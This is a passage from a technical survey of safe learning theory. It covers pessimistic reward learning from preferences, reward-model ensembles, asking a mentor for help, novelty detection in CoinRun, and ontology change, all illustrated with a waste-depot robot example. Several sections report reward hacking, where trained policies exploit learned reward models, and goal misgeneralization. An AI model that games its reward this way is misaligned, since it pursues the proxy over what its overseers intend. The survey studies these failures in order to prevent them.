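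## Pessimism over reward functions learned from human comparisons

Cohen and Hutter's agent observes a numerical reward at every step, and Kosoy's agent knows its reward function from the start. Developers of language models usually have only records of people choosing between two answers, and many reward functions fit those choices about equally well. A pessimistic learner keeps all of these functions and picks the policy with the best worst-case result across them. The proofs that this works assume realizability for both the reward function and the model of how people choose.

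### From choices to rewards

The comparison formula from the first section is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives every reward function r a log-likelihood, which is the sum over all n comparisons of

log σ(r(chosen option) − r(rejected option)).

The standard method, maximum likelihood, picks the reward function that makes the observed preferences most probable. Supervisors at the depot might watch 100 pairs of recordings, each showing the robot crushing one drum fast and another carefully, and prefer the fast one 60 times. The estimated reward difference is then ln(60/40), or about 0.41 in favour of fast crushing.

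Maximum likelihood can estimate rewards well and still lead to bad decisions. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) constructs a problem with four actions in which a policy that maximizes the estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. On the same problem, the loss of a pessimistic policy shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The danger comes from options that are rarely compared. If supervisors have compared a new press with the old one only once, and the new press happened to win, the likelihood of that result keeps rising as the new press's estimated reward rises. Maximum likelihood therefore gives the new press the highest reward that the class allows, and the robot uses it for every drum.

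### The worst case relative to a reference

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, keep every reward function in H whose log-likelihood is within a slack ζ of the maximum. This set resembles a version space for noisy data. With ζ = 3, the 100 comparisons above keep every reward difference between −0.09 and 0.91 in the set, so fast crushing might still be slightly worse than careful crushing.

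Because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, the lowest total reward in the set means little by itself. Zhan and colleagues therefore give each policy π the score

m(π) = min over r in the set of [J(π; r) − J(μ; r)],

where J is expected reward and μ is a fixed reference policy. They recommend using the policy that produced one of the two options in each compared pair. If careful crushing is the reference, it scores 0 and fast crushing scores −0.09, so the robot keeps working carefully. If supervisors had preferred fast crushing in 240 of 400 comparisons, the smallest difference in the set would be 0.16, and the robot would switch.

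### The guarantee and its data requirement

Let π̂ be the policy with the highest score and r* the true reward function. For a finite class, Zhan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true reward of π̂ falls short of any target policy's by at most

C κ √(c log(|H|/δ) / n),

where c is a constant.

The factor κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of σ over the possible reward differences. It is about 9.5 if rewards can differ by up to 2, and about 150 if they can differ by up to 5. People nearly always choose the better of two options whose rewards differ by 5, so their choices give little information about the exact size of the gap. The number of comparisons needed grows with κ², so the wider range requires about 250 times as many.

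C, the concentrability coefficient, measures how well the data cover the target policy. (This is a different sense of "cover" from the coverage of a prediction set.) Each r in H has an average error about how much better the target policy is than the reference, and a root-mean-square error about reward differences in the compared pairs. C is the largest ratio of the first error to the second, or zero if all the ratios are negative. If C is small, no reward function in H can fit the comparisons well and still badly underrate the target. When the target is the reference policy, C is zero, so π̂ is at least as good as the reference.

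A larger class makes realizability more plausible but can increase C. If H contains every possible function, C can be as large as the square root of the largest ratio between a sequence's probability under the target policy and its probability in the data. If each of 20 steps is twice as likely under the target policy as in the data, that ratio can exceed a million, and C can exceed 1,000.

Another result by Zhan and colleagues shows that covering each step separately is not enough. Suppose a robot handles two drums per shift, and supervisors compare whole shifts. In every recorded shift, the robot crushed one drum and set the other aside. Every recorded shift is then worth 1, whether crushing is worth 1 and setting aside 0, or the reverse. In both cases the supervisors are equally likely to prefer either of two shifts, so no number of comparisons can show whether the robot should crush both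 drums or neither.

When rewards are linear in known features, Zhu and colleagues' version of C depends only on those features, so engineers can calculate it for a given policy. At the depot, calculating it would therefore not alert them to reactive drums.

### Where the proof needs the true reward

The proof has four steps.

1. With high probability, no function in H has a log-likelihood more than ζ above that of r*. If r* is in H, it is therefore also in the set.
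2. Every function in the set comes close to r* on the reward differences in the compared pairs. The mean squared error is at most cκ² log(|H|/δ)/n.
3. Because r* is in the set, the true advantage of π̂ over the reference is at least m(π̂). This is at least the target's score, because π̂ has the highest score of all policies.
4. The loss is therefore at most the target's true advantage minus its score. That gap is the error of a single function in the set, and C times the error from step 2 bounds it.

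Step 3 fails if r* is missing, just as pessimism over world models loses its justification without the true world.

The argument still partly holds if realizability is only approximate. Suppose some r′ in H is within D of r* for every sequence of actions. If r′ is in the set, the true advantage of π̂ is at least its score minus 2D. But r′ may not stay in the set. An error of D in each reward can change a difference by 2D, which lowers the expected log-likelihood by up to D²/2 per comparison. With D = 0.1 and 10,000 comparisons, the expected log-likelihood of r′ can be 50 lower than that of r*, so a slack of ζ = 3 could exclude r′. Letting ζ grow in proportion to n would keep r′ in the set, but the set would stop shrinking as data accumulate.

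### When the model of human choice is wrong

The proof also assumes that people choose with the probabilities that the model predicts. If they don't, the result can fail even when r* is in H. Suppose a fire risk costs 4 units of reward and a small convenience is worth 1. The supervisors follow the Bradley–Terry formula 80% of the time and click at random otherwise. They avoid the fire risk in 88.6% of comparisons instead of 98.2%, and choose the convenience in 68.5% instead of 73.1%. From unlimited data, a learner that doesn't allow for random clicks estimates that the risk costs 2.05 and the convenience is worth 0.78. It therefore accepts a fire risk in exchange for three conveniences, although the true total reward is −1. Pessimism doesn't prevent this, because the set of plausible rewards shrinks around the wrong values.

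Mistakes that people make only in certain cases are harder to detect. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) analyses feedback that is biased on a fraction of cases. It describes two worlds that differ only in those cases and shows that a learner cannot reliably tell them apart with a limited number of questions, even if it chooses each question based on earlier answers. The obstacle disappears if the learner can direct its questions to the affected cases and get reliable answers there, which in the depot example would require knowing which drums the supervisors misjudge.

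### Bounds for a wrong reward function

Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns a high learned reward without being good. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as "decision-making under model misspecification". Recent bounds measure this misspecification in different ways.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) bounds the loss of a policy that is optimal for the learned reward. The bound is the largest error in the reward difference between any two answers, so one badly overrated answer is enough to make it large, even if that answer never appeared in the data.

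Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use an average instead. They study training that maximises reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the original model. The gap in true reward between training on a learned reward and training on r* is at most

C_λ × (standard deviation of r*) × (root-mean-square error of the learned reward),

where the standard deviation and the error are both averages over the original model's answers. The bound requires no hypothesis class, but C_λ can be as large as exp(2M/λ)/λ, where M is the largest absolute reward. For M = 1, that is 7.4 when λ = 1 and about five billion when λ = 0.1. A bad answer that the original model almost never gives adds little to the average error, but training with a weak penalty can make that answer common. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*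 (2026) gives a small example in which the learned reward looks predictive in training and yet optimising it lowers the true rate of acceptable answers.

Newer pessimistic methods have mostly kept the older assumptions. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes realizability to build a set of policies that contains the expert's with high probability. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the reward model itself pessimistic but still assumes a true reward function that people's choices reflect.

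With a KL penalty, pessimism may not be necessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves guarantees for a learner that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate without adjusting it for uncertainty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty has weight λ, the best policy never makes an answer more than e^(1/λ) times as likely as it was under the reference policy, which limits how far it can exploit a rarely compared answer. However, the central lemma bounds the gap between the best-fitting preference model and the true one, and this bound can fail if the true model is outside the model class.

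### Ensembles as a substitute for the set

Finding the pessimistic policy exactly is computationally hard in general, as Zhan and colleagues acknowledge. A practical substitute is to train an ensemble of reward models separately on the same task and use their lowest score in place of the minimum over the whole set.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested pessimism over an ensemble of reward models, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. This model labelled pairs of answers, and in some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They trained five much smaller reward models that differed only in their random seeds, then used them to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. With noisy labels, the true reward eventually fell when they picked by the average score,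 but not when they picked by the lowest score or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Ensembles improved the final true reward by about 30% without label noise and up to 75% with it. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules also needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough, whereas a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

Results with human preference data were less encouraging. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five language models from different random seeds and trained five reward models from each, giving 25 for each task and model size. The reward models' accuracies on data like the training data had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But on two of the tasks, two reward models with different pretraining chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the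 time. For summaries, an ensemble with varied pretraining beat the original model in 90% of cases, as judged by a larger reward model, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. Taking the lowest score in an ensemble generally worked less well than averaging the scores.

Taking the lowest score across an ensemble also requires the models' rewards to share a zero point, for the same reason that Zhan and colleagues need a reference policy. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each model to keep the sum of the two rewards in a pair close to zero. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) also takes a minimum over an ensemble, and centres each member's rewards using data that the member did not train on.

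Even the varied ensembles failed to detect some bad habits, because all their members rewarded them and so did not disagree. About 8% of the answers in the human dialogue data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's answers were. Summaries doubled in length, but when the goal was factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree usefully near the boundary between good and bad answers but can all extrapolate in the same wrong way far from their training data.

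### What later work found about shared errors

Adding members to the ensemble doesn't solve this. Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2026) prove that the true reward from training on the average of k reward models approaches the true reward from training on the mean of all the models that the process could produce, with a difference that shrinks like 1/√k. If that mean is wrong, a larger ensemble only reproduces its error more closely.

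Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much averaging helps. If k judges have errors with variance v and average correlation ρ, their mean has error variance

v(1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k).

With ρ = 0.5, five judges reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than half. In one audit, four real judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

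They also prove that a shared error can't be detected from the scores alone. If the true quality of some answers were higher by any amount, and every judge's error on them were lower by the same amount, all the scores would be the same. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as verified answers. Afrin and Shihab designed a certificate that uses two independent sources of such evidence to put an upper limit on the loss. With 80 pairs of maths answers it gave no useful limit, and they estimate that about 100,000 pairs would be needed.

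In one comparison of scoring rules, five judges rated 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. Choosing the answer whose lowest rating was highest gave a correct answer 10.8% of the time, and choosing the one with the highest average rating did so 10.0% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing a correct answer whenever there was one would have succeeded on about 37% of the problems. The answers came from a very small language model that was right only 3% of the time, so the test may not represent stronger systems.

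Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual scoring rules are versions of one formula,

−β log(average of e^(−r/β) over the ensemble).

The formula describes an imaginary opponent who shifts weight towards the lowest scores and incurs a penalty of β for each unit of KL divergence. It approaches the average when β is very large and the minimum when β is near zero. If eight members rate an answer 1 and two rate it −1, the average is 0.6, the formula gives 0.18 at β = 1, and the minimum is −1. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average matches the formula exactly if the scores are normally distributed, but in this example it can give a result below −1, lower than any member's rating. The opponent can only reweight scores that some member has given, so if all ten members wrongly rate the answer 1, the formula gives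 1 for every β.

One response is to penalise unfamiliar answers instead of disagreement. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network's errors tend to be larger on unusual answers, and the method subtracts a multiple of the error from the reward. They train the network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and test it on three sets of problems. The table gives the highest accuracy at any number of candidate answers, then the accuracy with 512.

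| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the damage from extra candidates in every test. On the two less familiar sets, using the penalty alone to choose the most typical answer worked better than giving the learned reward any weight. The penalty still relies on features that the reward model computes, so at the depot it would not single out a reactive drum.

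## Asking for help when a situation looks unfamiliar

An agent can also ask its mentor for help whenever a situation is too different from those the mentor has already handled. A guarantee for such an agent requires assuming that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in similar situations. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that under this and some further assumptions, an agent can avoid irreparable mistakes almost as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often.

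### The similarity assumption

At each step t, the agent sees an input x, a list of n numbers that describes the situation. It either takes an action or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. Let μₜ(x, y) be the probability of avoiding a catastrophe at step t if the agent takes action y, and let πᵐ be the mentor's policy. Local generalization requires a constant L such that, for any two inputs x and x′,

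|μₜ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μₜ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

The left side compares the safety, in situation x, of the action the mentor would take there and the action the mentor would take in x′. The difference can be at most L times the distance between the two situations. Suppose the depot's robot has a pressure gauge that reads from 0 to 1, L is 2, and the supervisors crushed a drum that read 0.30. If the next drum reads 0.31, crushing it is at most two percentage points riskier than what the supervisors would do with it.

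Cohen and Hutter's agent instead needs a prior that includes the true world, and Plaut and colleagues add that it must be able to compute how evidence changes the weights. A finite list of possible worlds meets both requirements but is often unrealistic. Plaut and colleagues' agent has no model of the world. It never observes μ, because people can see whether a fire broke out but not how probable it was. Its behaviour therefore doesn't depend on μ, and one guarantee covers every μ that satisfies the inequality. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) continues the Bayesian approach and proves a guarantee like Cohen and Hutter's about unprecedented events for an agent with a universal prior.

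Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If any departure from the mentor's choice could be fatal, the agent would have to match the mentor every time. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that rarely asks for help cannot do this, even when the mentor's policy is fairly easy to learn.

### Total risk instead of average risk

Standard theory measures regret, the gap between the agent's results and those of a reference policy, and requires only that the average regret per step go to zero. This requirement is too weak when one mistake is irreparable. Suppose a robot's extra risk of causing a fire averages 1/√T per drum over T drums. For 10,000 drums, that is 1% each, so the chance of avoiding a fire is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. For a million drums, the average risk falls to 0.1%, but the chance of avoiding a fire is even smaller.

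Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply together the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's, and the goal is for regret to go to zero as T, the planned length of the run, grows. Within a single run, risk only accumulates, but a robot that expects to handle more drums uses stricter settings from the start.

A small gap between the robot and its mentor means little if the mentor also does badly. If the mentor has a 1% chance of avoiding a fire and the robot has a 0.01% chance, the difference is less than one percentage point. In the 2025 conference presentation, Plaut and colleagues instead compare the logarithms of the two products, which gives a gap of 4.6 in this example.

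### Why local generalization is not enough

Local generalization alone does not make learning possible. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be anything and the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, the worst-case regret tends to 1, meaning that the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one. This is true even if the agent knows L and every future input in advance.

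The proof divides the gauge's range into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions (say, crushing fast or crushing slowly) is perfectly safe. The other is safe at the section's edges, but its risk rises to a small peak in the middle. A coin toss decides which action is the perfectly safe one in each section. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the perfectly safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization, and a question about one section gives no information about any other.

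Suppose there are a million drums and 10,000 sections, and L is 1. The wrong action's risk peaks at 1 in 20,000 and averages 1 in 40,000. If the robot asks 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections get none, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. It then takes the wrong action on about 450,000 drums, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. With as many sections as drums, each mistake would carry so little risk that even a robot that was always wrong would have at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The proof therefore uses a number of sections between the number of questions and the number of drums.

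### How the algorithm works

The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a class Π that the algorithm knows, and that Π is simple enough in one of two senses. Π can have a finite VC dimension if the inputs are "smooth", meaning that they do not concentrate too heavily in any small region. Otherwise, Π must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner when some policy in Π is right. Cut-offs on a gauge have an infinite Littlestone dimension but a VC dimension of 1, so they qualify if the readings are smooth.

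For two possible actions, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Replace Π with a finite list of policies that closely approximates it, and give each policy the same weight.
2. At each step, with a small probability p, ask the mentor and lower the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. Otherwise, pick a policy at random in proportion to the weights and see which action it proposes.
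4. Find the nearest stored case in which the mentor took that same action. If it is farther away than a set threshold, ask the mentor and store the answer. If not, take the proposed action.

Only cases with the same action count as precedents. If the chosen policy proposes crushing a drum that reads 0.31, a similar drum that the supervisors set aside does not make this one familiar.

The proof uses Steps 2 and 3, a version of the standard learning algorithm Hedge, to limit how many times the agent's action differs from the mentor's. It uses Step 4 to limit how much risk each difference adds. If the mentor took the same action in a case at distance r, local generalization means that the action adds at most Lr to the risk.

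For a million drums and one gauge, the paper's settings give p = 10% and a threshold of 0.0001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the robot differs from its mentor about 100 times, and each time adds at most 0.0001L of extra risk, for a total of about 0.01L. It asks roughly 100,000 questions at random and up to 10,000 more about unfamiliar readings.

More features make the guarantee much weaker. With n features and a run of T steps, the bound on total risk shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). With ten features, cutting the risk bound to a tenth requires a run 10²¹ times as long. In a million steps, the robot might ask about 720,000 questions, because it needs many precedents to cover a ten-dimensional space.

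### The mentor's policy must be in the class

The limit on the number of mistakes depends on Π. Hedge does nearly as well as the best policy in Π, which makes hardly any mistakes if Π contains the mentor's policy. If the best policy instead disagrees with the supervisors on 1% of drums, that is 10,000 mistakes in a million drums instead of 100. The bound on extra risk then rises from 0.01L to L, which guarantees nothing if L is 1.

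The limit on the loss from each mistake does not depend on Π, but a stricter threshold can't make up for the extra mistakes. To keep the total risk small, the threshold would have to shrink faster than 1/T, and the robot would then treat nearly every drum as unfamiliar.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this assumption realizability in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). They point out that it requires only that the mentor's policy be in Π, not that the policy be good. Without realizability, typical mistake bounds grow like √T, which is too fast for the rest of their proof. The assumption is less demanding than Cohen and Hutter's because it doesn't require a correct model of the world. But it resembles the assumption behind the 2021 imitator and is open to the same objection, that engineers are unlikely to find a class that contains a person's exact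 policy.

### Actions with lasting effects

The first paper compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, which can hide a disaster. A robot that wrecks the crusher on its first day can do no better afterwards, so it performs perfectly by this standard from then on. Plaut and colleagues note that Cohen and Hutter's guarantee about reward has the same weakness. Their follow-up instead compares the reward the agent earns in the situations it brings about with the reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point.

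Local generalization now also applies to transitions between situations. If the agent does in situation s what the mentor would do in s′, the resulting distribution over next situations may differ from the one under the mentor's own choice in s by a total variation distance of at most L times the distance between s and s′. The proof has three stages.

1. Start with a learner that sees the mentor's action after every step, and let it see only about k of the T actions, chosen at random. It then makes at most T/k times as many mistakes as the original learner would make in k steps.
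2. Add the check for familiar precedents. The total extra risk is then at most the number of mistakes times L times the threshold.
3. Show that if the total extra risk is at most R, however one defines a catastrophe within the limits of local generalization, the agent's total reward falls short of the mentor's by at most (T + 1)R.

The third stage works because catastrophe can be defined to include ending up in worse situations than the mentor would have reached. Such a mistake can eliminate all the reward from the remaining steps, so R has to go to zero in total and not just on average. If it does, the average loss of reward per step also goes to zero.

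Unlike Kosoy's result, this one allows infinitely many possible situations, but its bounds on lost reward and on the number of questions grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million steps, that expression is about 32,000 with one feature and 534,000 with ten. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

### Learning without a mentor

Sometimes no mentor is available. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can either follow a policy it learned in training or abstain. Abstaining earns 0 and reveals nothing about what the policy would have earned. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. They make four assumptions:

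- The policy's reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.
- The policy earns a positive reward at one completely familiar input, the origin.
- The inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- The agent knows L and how noisy the rewards are.

Caution is provably necessary, because an agent that always follows its policy in the first round can have an infinite expected loss if the average distance of inputs from the origin is infinite. But caution cannot always succeed. Suppose all T inputs lie at distance T, and the policy might either earn 1 every time or lose LT − 1 every time. A single trial could then lose about as much as the agent would forgo by abstaining for the whole run, so no agent can find out which is the case without risking a loss that large.

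The algorithm always abstains on inputs outside a ball of radius ln T around the origin. It divides the ball into small cubes and follows the policy in each cube until the results show, with high confidence, that the policy loses reward there. For T = 10,000 rounds, the radius is 9.2. If L is 1, a single trial loses little more than 9 on average. As T grows, fewer inputs fall outside the ball, and the average regret goes to zero.

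Inside the ball, however, the agent learns by taking losses, and the largest loss it may risk grows with T. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any error in their model stops being catastrophic if the run is long enough. That doesn't suit a depot, where a fire is just as unacceptable however many drums the robot will handle later. The algorithm needs no class of policies, but it still assumes that the true reward function belongs to the class of functions that change no faster than the known L. If the engineers set L too low, losses inside the ball can be much larger than they expect.

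Language models can also abstain, though without such guarantees. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a test by Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) in which 12 models carried out 144 simulated tasks with software tools. Telling the models exactly when to quit raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The test did not show whether a general reminder about safety would have worked as well.

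### Two drums that look alike

Suppose a harmless drum and a reactive one produce identical sensor readings, and crushing the reactive one has a 30% chance of starting a fire. If the supervisors see only those readings, they crush both drums. Local generalization holds for this pair because the supervisors take the same action on identical inputs. The theorem then guarantees that the robot does nearly as well as the supervisors, but this doesn't prevent fires, because the supervisors sometimes start them too.

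If the supervisors can check the delivery papers, they crush the harmless drum and set the reactive one aside. Their choice is not a function of the sensor readings, so Π cannot contain their policy. Adding reactivity to the input solves the mathematical problem, because if the two drums are then at distance 1, the inequality holds for them with L = 0.3. But the robot has no sensor for reactivity, so it still measures a distance of zero, finds a precedent and crushes the reactive drum. Plaut and colleagues list full observability among their limiting assumptions.

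A small visible difference doesn't help much. If the reactive drum's gauge reads 0.001 higher, L has to be at least 300. The bound of 0.01L on the total risk for a million drums is then at least 3, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

Plaut and colleagues' theorem can handle sharp changes like this one because it allows inputs other than raw readings. It works with any embedding, meaning any way of representing situations as points in space, that satisfies local generalization. The agent doesn't need to know the embedding or L, only how far the new case is from the nearest relevant precedent. In their example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray normally carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good embedding would place the two spots far apart. Similarly, an embedding could stretch the gauge's scale around the point where drums become dangerous.

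This flexibility is useful when danger changes abruptly with something the agent records. It does not help with drums whose readings are identical, because any embedding computed from the readings puts them at the same point, which makes "harmless to crush" an inexpressible concept.

Requiring a suitable embedding to exist is also a very weak assumption, because one always does. For example, each drum could have a single coordinate that is 1 if the mentor would crush it and 0 if not. For two drums that the mentor would treat alike, the left side of the inequality is zero. Any other two are at distance 1, so the inequality holds with L = 1. But measuring distances in this embedding would reveal the mentor's choice without anyone asking. The full assumption is therefore demanding because it requires the ability to measure the right distances. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect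 detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. Plaut lists as an open question whether existing novelty detectors measure similarity in a suitable space.

### Novelty detectors in a video game

AI agents often fail to notice that they need help. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), leading models completed 75–89% of tasks when they had all the information they needed, but only 4–24% when some was missing and they had to decide whether to ask for it. Training a model with 32 billion parameters improved both its questions and its results.

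Experiments with the video game CoinRun test whether an agent asks for help when its surroundings change. The agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin worth 10 points. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training. The training levels don't show whether the goal is the coin or the end of the level, so a cautious agent should ask for help.

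*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes another remedy, a training method that requires some training levels where the two goals differ. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that tried to extrapolate the intended goal got the coin in 71.7% of new levels. A simple baseline that kept moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.5%, so an agent can often get the coin by accident.

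Czempin, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested asking for help, and Plaut reports their results. Once the agent asked, an expert played the rest of the level. They varied how readily each method asked, then compared average scores at the same rate of asking. Their baseline decided at random whether to hand each level to the expert at the start. Average scores ranged from roughly 8.2 to 9.6 points. Neither an ensemble nor Deep SVDD, a standard novelty detector that learns what typical training data look like, did better than the random baseline.

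The two best methods were simple. In one, the agent asked for help when its most likely action had a low probability. In the other, it asked with the same probability at every step. An agent using the second method is more likely to have asked the longer a level lasts, so it tends to hand over levels in which it has missed the coin and is stuck at the wall. This works only because reaching the wall does no harm. Plaut suggests changing the game so that the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) offers a benchmark for deciding when to ask for help in a range of environments, with experts the agent did not encounter in training.

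A preliminary study helps explain why the detectors failed. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, ran each method on 1,000 levels and returned control to the agent after every answer. They tried five measures of the agent's uncertainty about its next action. They also applied Deep SVDD to the screen image and to the agent's internal representation of it. Asking at random steps clearly beat all five uncertainty measures and did about as well as Deep SVDD. With the uncertainty measures, the agent rarely asked for help when it reached the coin and mostly asked at the far wall, after it had made its mistake.

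Trinh and colleagues then trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask for help. This would be unrealistic in practice, but it showed what was possible. Both controllers did far better than the other methods. The controller given the screen image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it was not. The controller given only the agent's internal state asked 6.1% of the time with the coin in view and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all, because the agent could succeed in training by running to the right and never needed to recognise the coin. A detector that relied on this internal state therefore could not detect that the coin had moved, even when the coin was visible on the screen.

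## Concepts that the old world model cannot express

The CoinRun agent could not notice that the coin had moved because nothing in its internal state represented the coin. Similarly, the depot's robot cannot recognize reactive drums because its world model does not represent reactivity. Suppose the engineers buy a reactivity test and give the robot a world model with three features instead of two. By comparing the two models, they can work out which concepts the old hypotheses could have matched, and how much error even the best old hypothesis must make on the others.

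### Which concepts fit the old descriptions

Let g be the function that turns each new description into the old description of the same situation. At the depot, g deletes the result of the reactivity test. It turns eight new descriptions into four old ones, so it merges them in pairs. In general, a group is the set of all new descriptions that g turns into the same old description.

A reward function R on the new descriptions is expressible in the old model if some function f of the old descriptions satisfies R(z) = f(g(z)) for every new description z. Such an f exists exactly when R is constant on every group.

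To prove both directions, first suppose that R(z) = f(g(z)) for every z. If g merges z with z′, then f receives the same input for both, so R(z) = R(z′). Conversely, if R is constant on every group, let f give each old description the single value that R takes on its group. Then R(z) = f(g(z)) for every z.

"Harmless to crush" is true of only one of the eight new descriptions, which is dry, unlabelled and non-reactive. In three of the four pairs, both drums leak or carry a hazard label, so the concept is false of each. In the remaining pair, both drums are dry and unlabelled, but one is reactive. The concept is true only of the non-reactive drum, so no function of the old descriptions can match it. Of the 2⁸ = 256 yes/no rules on the new descriptions, only 16 give both drums in every pair the same answer, and these are the robot's original sixteen rules. A huge neural network with only the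 original two inputs could not express the concept either, because it would give the same output for both drums in a pair.

### The smallest possible error

When a concept is inexpressible, one can still ask how close the old model can get. For a finite set of descriptions, the smallest achievable worst-case error is

min over f of max over z |R(z) − f(g(z))| = ½ × (the largest spread within a group),

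where a group's spread is its highest reward minus its lowest. To see why, take a group with highest reward M and lowest reward m. Whatever number f gives to the whole group, its distances from M and from m add up to at least M − m, so one of them is at least half of that. Choosing the midpoint, (M + m)/2, for every group achieves the bound.

Suppose crushing a harmless drum is worth 1, crushing a reactive one is worth −99 because of the fire risk, and setting a drum aside is worth 0. The spread for crushing dry, unlabelled drums is then 100. The best reward function in the old world model values crushing them at −49, so it is wrong by 50 about both kinds. If the target is a yes/no label, coded as 1 and 0, the smallest possible error is ½, and the robot achieves it by answering "0.5". A rule that must answer yes or no is wrong by 1 about one of the two drums.

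The formula contains no sample size. More labels can help the robot find the best old rule, but they can't improve that rule.

### When a world model changes

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) studies what happens to a goal when an agent replaces its world model, or "ontology". A goal defined in terms of the old model's states may have no clear meaning in the new one. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis and argues that the agent has to resolve it before planning.

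Many changes are harmless. For example, if the engineers add a camera that records colour, g deletes the colour. Colour makes no difference to whether a drum is safe to crush, so the concept is constant on every group and the old rule still works.

De Blanc's own example is nearly as mild. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells, and its goal is to stand in the rightmost cell. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc carries the goal over with a map φ from new states to old ones, so a new state s is worth U(φ(s)), where U is the old utility function. If the map is probabilistic, the new value is an average of old values.

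He chooses φ and a map in the reverse direction by testing how well each model can stand in for the other. He translates a state into the other model, predicts the result of an action there, translates the result back and compares it with the original model's prediction. A search program looked for the pair of maps that minimized the total KL divergence between these predictions, including predictions of what the agent would see. In the best of ten runs, φ matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one. It matched the new middle cell to each of the two old inner cells with a probability of about one half. The right-hand cell kept its value of 1 and every other cell kept its value of 0, as intuition suggests.

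The method would have worked less well if the agent's goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left. The new middle cell would then have been worth about 0.5, which reflects the map's uncertainty rather than anyone's preferences. A more serious limit is that the method averages old values, so no new situation can be worth less than the worst old one. If φ treats reactive and ordinary dry drums alike, the translated reward does too, and a robot that had just acquired a reactivity sensor would keep crushing both.

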